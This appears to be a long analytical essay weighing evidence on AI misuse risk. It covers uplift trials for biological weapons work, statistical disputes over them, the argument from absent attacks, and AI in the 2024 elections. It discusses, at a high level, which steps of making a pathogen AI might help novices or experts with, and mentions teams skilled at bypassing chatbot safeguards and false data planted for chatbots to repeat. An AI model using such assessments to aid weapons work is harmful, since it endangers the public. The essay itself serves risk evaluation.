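The teams' individual scores imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.25 to +0.8 points for the effect of a model. The study is therefore reasonable evidence against an average gain of a full point. It shows much less about each model separately. For LLM A, the interval is about −1.8 to +2.0, and two extra points would have turned a typical plan with serious flaws into one with modest flaws.

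Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a change of about one point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 points would have required a sample ten times as large. The one-point estimate overstates the study's sensitivity, because scores varied so much that a true gain of that size would have reached statistical significance only about half the time. The result is still stronger evidence against a one-point gain than the study's power alone suggests, because the teams with a model did slightly worse than those without one.

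Much of the scatter came from differences between the teams. An extra team skilled at bypassing chatbot safeguards scored 5.24, the highest of all. Its plan, however, skipped a round of discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues attribute this team's success on the biology to careful reading of published papers rather than to the model. When teams differ this much, a modest effect of the model is very hard to detect.

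RAND's researchers nevertheless conclude that planning such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023. Their best evidence is that no plan, with or without a model, scored as satisfactory. They add that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". RAND's summary states that the models "did not measurably change the risk", which is accurate provided the word "measurably" is kept.

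OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The biologists in that half had a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and graders who didn't know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of ten.

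The average accuracy score was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students. Completeness scores were 0.82 and 0.41 points higher, respectively. GPT-4 did not save any time. None of the differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, called this good news, "sort of". The newsletter item *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* went further and reported "negligible additional risk".

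A statistically insignificant result doesn't justify calling an effect "negligible", or even saying that it is "at most" a certain size. OpenAI acknowledges that a trial of this size could detect only very large effects. It also interprets its results as a sign that the unrestricted GPT-4 may help experts find dangerous information. OpenAI suggests that its conclusion differs from that of Mouton and colleagues because, among other reasons, it used a special version of the model, a larger sample and individuals instead of teams.

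### The dispute over OpenAI's statistics

OpenAI ran a separate test for each measure, task and group. Twenty tests at the 5% level should produce about one false positive even if there is no real effect. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, so each of twenty tests would need a p-value below 0.25%. OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, which would have made the correction unnecessary.

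In February 2024 Marcus argued that this footnote undermined the reassuring reading. He thought the correction is meant for researchers who test many unrelated hypotheses and report whichever one succeeds. OpenAI's study had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate, and a single test of it came out positive. Marcus also pointed out that accuracy was higher with GPT-4 in nine of the ten comparisons, and that with only 25 people in each condition, the study could not have shown that there was no effect.

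The central objection is largely right. Correcting for multiple tests makes a positive result more convincing, but it lowers the power and so makes a null result less convincing. If a test has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, correcting for ten tests reduces that chance to about 46%. Someone who thought there was a 40% probability that the effect was real would then lower it to only 26% after a null result, instead of 12%. In a study meant to provide early warning, such a strict correction makes a reassuring result more likely even when the effect is real.

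The case for dropping the correction would be stronger if OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main measure beforehand. It had five measures, and GPT-4 made no clear difference to three of them. Choosing accuracy after seeing the results brings back some of the problem the correction is meant to solve. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement and so make significance easier to reach.

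Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. The biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and Marcus compares this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks. If the group with GPT-4 happened to include a few stronger biologists, it would tend to do better on every task, so the five results are not independent. Marcus also notes that experts with GPT-4 were four times as likely to succeed at one of the tasks, but this compares four people out of 25 with one out of 25. If those five would have succeeded with or without GPT-4, chance alone would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about one time in six.

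The footnote presumably refers to the biologists' gain of 0.88 points. For that gain to pass an uncorrected one-sided test, its 95% confidence interval can't have extended below about −0.2 or above about 1.9. So the study was evidence against a gain of several points, but it didn't rule out a gain of nearly two points out of ten, which isn't obviously mild.

The data even favoured an uplift. If the result only just passed the uncorrected test, it was about four times as probable with a true gain of 0.88 points as with no gain. Someone who had thought an uplift 40% likely could reasonably have moved up towards 70%. That is the most favourable calculation, because it uses the gain that best fits the data. The rule for nulls can't show this because it uses only the fact that a result was not significant. The estimate and its interval are a better guide when they are available.

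Marcus proposed a larger study of experts with a single test specified in advance, which would have largely settled the question. He also warned that a reassuring result for GPT-4 would not carry over to later models. By June 2025, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI expected some successors to its o3 model to reach its high-risk level for biology. That expectation is compatible with little or no effect in 2024, because the models had changed.

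### The smallest effect that matters

Marcus is right that nobody can prove an effect to be exactly zero. But a study can show that an effect is too small to matter, provided that someone has said what size would matter. The better practice is to name that size before the study begins, and afterwards to check whether the confidence interval excludes it. Righetti's ten-point threshold for an AI laboratory coach is of this kind. Here is how three hypothetical trials would fare against it:

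| People in each group | Success without and with a chatbot | 95% interval for the gain | Significant? | Excludes a gain of 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% and 30% | −7 to +27 points | No | No |
| 1,000 | 20% and 21% | −2.5 to +4.5 points | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 20% and 22% | +0.4 to +3.6 points | Yes | Yes |

The trials with 50 and 1,000 people in each group would both produce the headline "no significant effect", but only the larger one is reassuring, because it rules out the gain that people were worried about. The trial with 5,000 would produce the headline "AI significantly helps beginners", although it also rules out that gain.

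The threshold is hard to choose. OpenAI admits that it doesn't know how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and that the answer may change as laboratory services become easier to obtain. Any threshold therefore depends on a threat model. Setting it before the results are in stops either side from moving it afterwards.

Marcus writes that in the case of biological weapons "even a tiny effect could literally be world-changing". That may be true, but even if a chatbot had no effect, a trial would typically need more than 12,000 people in each group to rule out a gain of one percentage point. Anyone who considers a gain that small dangerous has to look for reassurance elsewhere, for example in evidence about the later steps of an attack.

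Researchers can also choose a significance threshold other than the conventional 5%. OpenAI notes that the convention exists mainly to prevent false positives, but in a test for danger a false negative may do far more harm. If researchers accepted a false positive rate of 20%, the power of a one-sided test would rise from 80% to about 95%, and a null result would lower someone's belief that a model is dangerous from 40% to 4%. But the test would also wrongly flag one in five harmless models.

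## Whether a trial measures the threat it stands for

Even a trial with high statistical power measures only how particular models affected particular people on particular tasks. The people who cite it usually want to answer a broader question, such as whether someone with a grudge could make a pathogen. Using the trial to answer that question requires a separate, non-statistical argument that its results apply there too.

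In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the biochemist Batalis (2026) recommends asking what an AI safety test measured and what claims that measurement supports. Many people who can't name the capital of Laos could pick it from a list of four cities, so open and multiple-choice questions test different things. Likewise, a model that is good at spotting errors planted in a published laboratory protocol may not be able to help someone work out why an experiment failed. Batalis points out that a result can be valid without supporting the broader claim people base on it.

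Both sides of the misuse debate go from test results to conclusions about real attacks without justifying the step. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. This doesn't show that anyone with a chatbot can now make a virus, because the test measured written answers, not laboratory work. Nor can we conclude that terrorists would get no help from a chatbot because a group of beginners got little.

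### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory test of whether AI helps novices with biology lab work. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and the other 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen out dangerous requests.

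The participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus that can't copy itself. Each task had a goal but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods. They also had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Their only training was in safety and, for four hours beforehand, in how to use AI models. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

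The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so. The risk ratio, which is the AI group's success rate divided by the other group's, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and also with AI more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

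The results for the separate tasks look a little better for AI:

| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The difference in success at growing cells came closest to statistical significance (p = 0.059). People with AI also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and the difference in success was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks using a statistical model they chose after seeing the results. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Their 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability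 if the model's assumptions hold, runs from 0.74 to 2.62.

The researchers also broke the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group finished. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the same people worked through consecutive steps and an early lead carries over into later ones. Still, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

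### How much the null is worth

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial had too little statistical power. They had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, but hardly anyone did. They estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. Those effects would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12% or 17%.

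Under the rule for null results, someone who had been 40% confident of the smaller effect should have lowered that to about 31%, and someone who had been 40% confident of the larger effect should have lowered it to about 16%. Calculating from the counts gives lower figures, about 22% and 10%, because the AI group did slightly worse than the other group.

The trial is more reassuring about how many extra people succeeded. The counts imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10 to +7 percentage points for the difference between the groups. At least for these people, these models and eight weeks of work, that excludes the ten-point gain that Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had proposed as the threshold for an AI laboratory coach. But so few people finished without AI that a model could have nearly doubled their success rate and still stayed under that threshold. Whether such an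 increase is small depends on how many people would try, which no laboratory trial can measure.

### What the trial left out

Many features of the trial probably made AI look less useful than it could be to a real attacker. The participants were beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas someone with training can check a model's suggestions and build on the good ones. The participants also worked alone, while an attacker might have accomplices. They had 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, and were not allowed to study at home.

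They may also have used the models badly. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a dish of cells is an obvious thing to show a model that can interpret pictures. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think less of its help, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Better elicitation, meaning more skill at getting a model to show the most it can do, might have changed the result. But the people who used the models most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more use alone was apparently not enough. (That comparison isn't conclusive either, since people who are struggling may ask for more help.)

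Other features made the work easier than an attack would be. Participants worked in a laboratory already stocked with the equipment and materials. They did each task separately, without having to combine them into one process, and the researchers had simplified the DNA assembly. Active Site notes that the virus in the trial is generally considered simpler to make than influenza. The researchers had also switched off safety filters that a member of the public would have faced.

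The two lists affect different quantities, so they can't simply be offset against each other. Free materials and simpler tasks raise the success rate in both groups, so the 5% or 7% who finished probably overstates how many beginners could do the whole job at home. But this doesn't mean the trial overstates the difference between the groups. If AI is good at planning and organising, a trial that does the organising for everyone removes one way AI could have helped. The effect of banning questions in online forums is also ambiguous. The ban applied to both groups, but it may have hurt the people without AI more, because they had no chatbot to ask instead. Lifting it could therefore have reduced the AI group's advantage.

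The trial supports, with some confidence, the fairly narrow claim that in mid-2025 having a chatbot did not make a beginner working alone in a ready-made laboratory much more likely to finish this work in eight weeks. It is at best indirect evidence about a trained biologist, a team or a model from late 2026.

### Why the beginners failed

People soon explained the trial's headline result in two incompatible ways. Some thought it confirmed that biology depends on tacit knowledge gained at the bench, while others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because a better model can correct bad advice more easily than it can teach manual skill.

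In November 2026, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio published an analysis of the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on the DNA assembly task. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and the right method for joining them, which a person can do entirely at a computer.

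Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as requesting the correct ones. Only 12 finished the task, so most of the failures seemed to have happened at the bench. But many of the 56 had ordered incorrect pieces along with the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that 27 people had used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 of the 60 with a plan that could have worked.

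If 12 of 56 people with a sound plan had succeeded, the success rate for the manual work would have been 21%. With 12 of 29, it is 41%. If all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished, or a third of the AI group instead of 16%. This is a high estimate, because the people who chose the right pieces were probably more careful or more able than the rest, and some of the others would have failed at the manual work anyway, as Rodriguez and colleagues concede.

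The reanalysis therefore weakens the argument from tacit knowledge but doesn't refute it. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, at least 31 had a plan that couldn't have worked, and the transcripts show that the models frequently gave wrong advice. Yet 17 people with a workable plan also failed, and a lack of practical skill is the natural explanation for their failure. It is also hard to tell how much the model and the user each contributed to a bad plan, because the older models answered poorly when questions were badly written, as beginners' questions often are.

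Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with poor questions. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. But their evidence is about the models' answers, and the 2025 trial had already shown that good answers don't reliably lead to finished experiments. Their evidence is still better than an ordinary benchmark score, because the researchers knew that these errors had stopped real people. Only another trial could establish how many of those people would have finished with better advice.

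### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Some of the disagreement about tacit knowledge comes from using one term for many different skills. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) sort these skills by how long they take to learn. They think a person can learn manual techniques, such as measuring liquids or keeping a sample sterile, in days with supervision and in weeks without it. Learning to recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and developing the judgement to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that experts are right to call this judgement a barrier, but that the simplest routes to biological harm need only the basic skills.

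As evidence that ordinary people can acquire those skills, they note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year take part in an international competition to engineer living systems. These figures show that the skills are common, but they are weaker evidence about a person working alone, since students can ask teachers and classmates what went wrong.

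The trial is better evidence here because its participants had no teachers. Experts had expected beginners to find growing human cells hard, since people traditionally learn sterile technique and how to judge the health of cells from a mentor. Yet 55% of the group without AI succeeded within eight weeks, so Jia and her co-authors seem to be right about that skill, and AI was hardly needed. But only 12% of the same group produced the virus, even though they had a simplified task and all the materials. "Basic skills" may each be easy enough to learn, but most beginners may still fail at a procedure that combines many of them.

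AI may help more with some kinds of tacit knowledge than with others. Jia and colleagues describe a "weak" form, which experts could write down but usually don't. A language model might well supply that, having learned from many papers, manuals and forum posts. For manual skills, a model can describe the movement, but the person still has to practise it.

Other evidence suggests that AI still helps least with hands-on laboratory work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. According to the report, researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. Professional scientists already have the manual skills that beginners lack, though, so their experience doesn't settle how much AI would help a beginner.

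Expert judgement also remains difficult for the models themselves. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five models the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked them what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, satisfied about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. There were only 20 tasks, and the criteria reflected what the laboratory had decided, which may not always have been the only sensible choice. Even so, it is too early to assume that today's models can replace an experienced scientist in planning open-ended research. Copying a documented procedure requires much less of that ability.

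### On paper and at the bench

The contrast between written and practical work is clearest in a study that used many of the same models as the Active Site trial. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

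The main finding is that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That interval is for an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times. Experts using only the internet had also attempted four of the problem sets, and the beginners with AI did better than the experts on three of them. The study had only 57 participants, and just ten of them answered the written and multiple-choice questions, so the result is based on more questions than people.

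In one of the eight sets, the beginners with AI did no better than the others, scoring 0.53 against 0.58. Everyone doing that task started with the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect this removed much of AI's advantage, because the hard part was finding the right source. If so, uplift depends heavily on what the comparison group already has, and an attacker who had found the right paper would gain less from a chatbot than one who hadn't.

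The models often did better alone than the beginners who were using them. This supports the suspicion that people in such studies don't get the most out of the models. It also suggests that a beginner who simply followed the model's answers might do better than one who questioned them, at least on written problems. Some developers now test models without a human partner. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation of how much of a laboratory workflow the GPT-6.2 Astra model could carry out by itself, in simulation and with benign organisms. A simulation leaves out problems that slow people down in a real laboratory, such as spilled samples and unlabelled equipment.

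Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models may be "materially lowering one of the most important historical barriers" to biological weapons, by which they mean expertise and tacit technical knowledge. Their results support the part about expertise, but they didn't observe anyone doing practical work, and they call how such work relates to their findings an urgent open question. Active Site's researchers found a much smaller effect in the laboratory, if any, with models of the same generation. The two results are compatible, but anyone who cites only the fourfold figure as a measure of danger leaves out the more relevant experiment.

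People sometimes cite a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory as evidence on the other side. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten employees without laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 as well as the internet finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the same four people would have finished whichever group they were in, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about one time in four. After a second attempt the totals were four and three, and when the researchers tested the samples, they found the protein in three from the AI group and two from the other. Staff had helped people who got stuck, which would tend to hide any difference.

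The Los Alamos task was too easy to reveal much, since most people could do it without AI. The Active Site sequence was so hard that almost nobody finished it, with or without AI. A trial can detect uplift only on tasks that beginners usually fail without AI but could manage with it, and researchers have to guess in advance which tasks those are.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should give up formal significance tests and instead describe in detail where AI helps and where it misleads. In an earlier version of their study, ChatGPT with vision and speech kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. A success rate would not have revealed this error, and the notebooks from the Active Site trial were just as revealing. But a company that has promised stronger safeguards once uplift reaches a certain size needs to estimate that size, which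 requires enough participants, however detailed the observations are.

### People who already know some biology

Trials with experts address a different threat model, in which AI helps a trained person overcome a particular obstacle. In 2026, Anthropic ran two such trials for its Claude Mythos Preview model, one on virology protocols and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluations, the participants were biologists with doctorates or equivalent training but no expertise in weapons.

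In the virology trial, people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their protocols, according to the companion notes, *Section 2*. With the older Claude Opus 4.6, the average was 6.6. None of the protocols was complete. In the other trial, graders found no plan that had benefited greatly from the model and also looked likely to succeed.

The fall in errors is substantial, but some of it may be noise, because the average for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5.6 and people appeared to do worse with its successor. The fall also isn't a measure of uplift, since it compares one model with another. Like the planning studies of 2024, these trials ended with a document, and nobody asked the participants to test their protocols at the bench. An expert whose protocol had four serious errors might or might not have found and fixed them there.

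Anthropic had earlier run a similar trial on people with less training. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. Zhang and colleagues report that the uplift was notable and contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4. The groups were too small to measure the uplift well, but the result was a reasonable ground for caution.

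Anthropic has since gone further and treats several of its models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. MCNAIR notes this in a review of the company's assessment and wants Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants. The 2025 trial doesn't contradict the company's judgement, because that judgement concerns much newer models and people who may have more training than the trial's beginners. We also can't tell from the judgement what a laboratory trial with these models would find. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still referred to uplift studies with more advanced models as something for the future.

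### Trials that can't keep up

This is partly because laboratory trials are slow. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Righetti recalls that companies launched four new frontier models while the participants were still at work. A team of four had spent more than a year setting up the trial. A company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

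Money is less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is between the $0.4 million and $2.9 million that Righetti gives for developing two leading biology benchmarks. Righetti thinks people who can run such a study are scarcer than money, and proposes that dedicated teams carry out a large trial about every six months. Companies would keep using quick benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would show how far to trust those benchmarks. This assumes that a company can strengthen its safeguards if a trial reveals a problem after a model's release, which it can't do with an open model.

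Righetti considers the trial very informative, partly because the result surprised most of the experts who had made forecasts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. The trial also showed how well beginners do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement. But Righetti says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what AI would do in the real world, and that this one directly tested only one threat model. A trial of whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit, success is hard to define without an established procedure, and the research itself could be dangerous.

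Righetti also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. The filters that block dangerous biological requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and early versions tend to refuse legitimate scientists too. A company that waited for a clear positive result would have to choose between delaying its model and releasing it with untested filters.

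## What the absence of attacks shows

Laboratory trials are slow and can only imitate an attack, so many sceptics prefer a simpler kind of evidence, which is that the predicted attacks haven't come. Written out step by step, their argument is:

1. Capable AI models have been open to the public for years.
2. If the models gave attackers much help, we would have seen attacks that relied on it.
3. We have not seen such attacks.
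4. Therefore the models do not give attackers much help.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. For some kinds of misuse, the premise that we have seen no attacks is false, since companies have recorded AI-aided cyberattacks and frauds. For a man-made epidemic or a stolen election, the doubtful premise is that we would have seen one by now. That is true only if there has been enough opportunity and time for one to happen, and people were likely to notice it and trace it to AI. Doctors face the same problem when a drug trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

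An opportunity is an occasion when someone with a motive could have used a model to do the harm. A gang that sends fraudulent text messages has thousands of opportunities a week. Very few people want to start an epidemic, so there may be only a handful of opportunities for that in a decade.

The time without an attack should be counted from when models became good enough to help with one, which may be long after chatbots reached the public. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), tests clearly showed that the company's 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance about its current models. If the change came in 2026, the absence of attacks in earlier years is evidence about weaker models. An attack also takes time to prepare, so someone who began in the summer of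 2026 might still be preparing.

A common harm can go unrecorded as AI misuse if nobody can tell that AI was involved. In April 2026 Anthropic discovered a network of more than 20 dating apps whose operator advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, while hired workers handled the video calls. Anthropic could tell because the personas ran on Claude, but a user who lost money could have reported fraud with no good way of knowing that AI was involved.

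### The rule of three

A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a particular complication can't conclude that it never happens. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommends a formula now known as the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. For the surgeon, that is 3/300, or 1%. If the true risk were 1%, the chance of 300 operations without the complication would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher risk would make that chance even smaller.

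The rule also works for events spread over time. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the probability of seeing none in *t* years is

e^(−*rt*)

If attacks happen at an average rate of *r* a year, the probability of seeing none in *t* years falls to 5% when *rt* is about 3, so the upper limit for the rate is about 3/*t*. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, four years ago. Zero attacks since then is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about 0.75 a year, or three every four years.

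| True rate of attacks | Chance of seeing none in four years |
|---|---|
| One a century | 96% |
| One a decade | 67% |
| 0.75 a year | 5% |
| One a month | Practically zero |

Four years without an attack are strong evidence against monthly attacks, but almost no evidence against a danger of one attack a century, because four years would very probably pass without an attack even if that danger were real. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that AI has left the rate at one attack a century or raised it to one a decade. After four years without an attack, they should still give the higher rate a 41% chance.

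Righetti's estimates for a lone-wolf epidemic are lower still, at 0.15% a year without AI and about 1% with an AI laboratory coach. Even if such a coach had been available for all four years, the lack of an epidemic would reduce the odds that it had raised the risk that much by only about 3%. Halving those odds would take roughly 80 years without an epidemic.

These calculations assume that people would notice every attack and trace it to AI. If they would do so only half the time, the upper limit on the rate doubles to 1.5 a year. If models have been capable enough for only one year, the limit rises to 3 a year even with perfect detection.

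The rule can also mislead people who are worried about AI if they treat its upper limit as an estimate. Multiplying Righetti's central death toll of 2.5 million by the upper limit of 0.75 gives nearly 1.9 million expected deaths a year, compared with 25,000 if the yearly chance is 1%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using a deliberately cautious upper limit in later calculations, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". A candid estimate would use everything we know about the danger, including how rare such epidemics were before AI.

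The absence of reported attacks is much more informative when there have been thousands of opportunities for them. Suppose criminals send AI-written letters to 10,000 bank customers, and anyone who lost money would certainly complain. If nobody complains, the letters probably fool fewer than 3 people in 10,000. But this inference depends on customers being willing to complain. *Missing data as data* makes this point with burglaries. A city probably has very few if 99% of its residents report none, but we should be less confident if only 10% have answered.

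### The elections of 2024

Elections offer many opportunities to misuse AI, and the warnings before the 2024 votes were dire. That January, the World Economic Forum named false information as the most severe short-term global risk and said that AI was amplifying it. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* recalls that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians (realistic AI-made recordings or images) to "an atomic bomb". The article also describes an early incident that seemed to confirm these fears. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote.

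Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that no such disaster would happen, because AI does not make false content cheaper to distribute. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* describes how, after the elections, they reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections around the world. In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice openly used a cloned one to greet voters, and Venezuelan journalists had AI presenters read the news so that the government couldn't punish the journalists for it.

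Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what similar content would have cost without AI in each of the 39 deceptive cases, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. An impersonator could have recorded the Biden message, and anyone with editing software could have faked an endorsement. Kapoor and Narayanan also cite a News Literacy Project count in which "cheap fakes", such as a video slowed down to make a speaker sound drunk, were seven times as common as AI-generated content in the American campaign. They think false stories succeed mainly among people who already want to believe them and so don't need a sophisticated fake.

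The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reached a similar conclusion. TechInformed reports that by May 2024 the institute's researchers had found AI interference in only 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023. *Turing research discounts deepfake influence on elections as govts ramp up regulation*, from Biometric Update, reports that they later counted 16 viral AI fakes in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections. In January 2025 the lead researcher, Stockwell, told a parliamentary committee that there was "no conclusive evidence" of a meaningful effect on any result in 2024 (*Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*). Stockwell's main explanation was that AI produced little of the misleading content in circulation, and that the people who saw it often already agreed with it.

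The small number of recorded deepfakes is good evidence that the flood many people feared did not happen. Fact-checkers and journalists were looking for fakes across many elections, and a fake has to be public to persuade many voters. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that WIRED's database may be missing many entries, but another list covering a longer period had only 133.

The evidence that AI changed no election results is weaker, because a small change would be hard to notice. Suppose a candidate wins a seat by 300 votes out of 40,000, and deepfakes persuaded one voter in 200 to switch to the winner. Those 200 people moved the margin by 400 votes, enough to decide the election. But a typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points and couldn't detect a shift of half a point. Stockwell thinks the risk is higher in local races, where voters may be more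 open-minded and fewer people check for fakes. CREST's *Disinformation*, a review of the year's elections, found little direct evidence that online influence operations had any effect, but noted that such operations in conflict zones were "almost completely unstudied".

The Turing Institute also looked for harms other than a changed result, and found that some voters were unsure which material was real and that fake pornography had distressed female politicians. The alarm over AI did some damage too. Software appeared to have altered one British candidate's profile picture, so rumours spread that he did not exist, and he received online abuse. Stockwell seems to have been well calibrated about all this, saying in UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024) that the lack of evidence was reassuring but that "there can be no complacency".

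### Persuasion and the 2026 midterms

Researchers have since found that AI can change political opinions under experimental conditions. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people talk to language models about policy issues. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), puts the effect on people's stated agreement with a political statement at 12 percentage points. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.8 points more persuasive. Training a model on whether it had convinced people increased the effect further.

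A 12-point change is large for a political campaign, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can only influence people who already agree. But the researchers supplied the audience, whereas outside a study someone has to persuade voters to spend several minutes discussing politics with a chatbot, and the other side can respond. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues saw little systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread or more effective than manipulation by humans. They note that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. AI also seems to make written propaganda cheaper but not much more persuasive. In one experiment they cite, AI-written articles moved opinion by 21 points and real covert propaganda moved it by 23.

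The forms of misuse have also changed. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) describes attempts to reduce turnout in the 2025 elections, more sophisticated fakes that are harder to debunk, and false data planted for chatbots to repeat.

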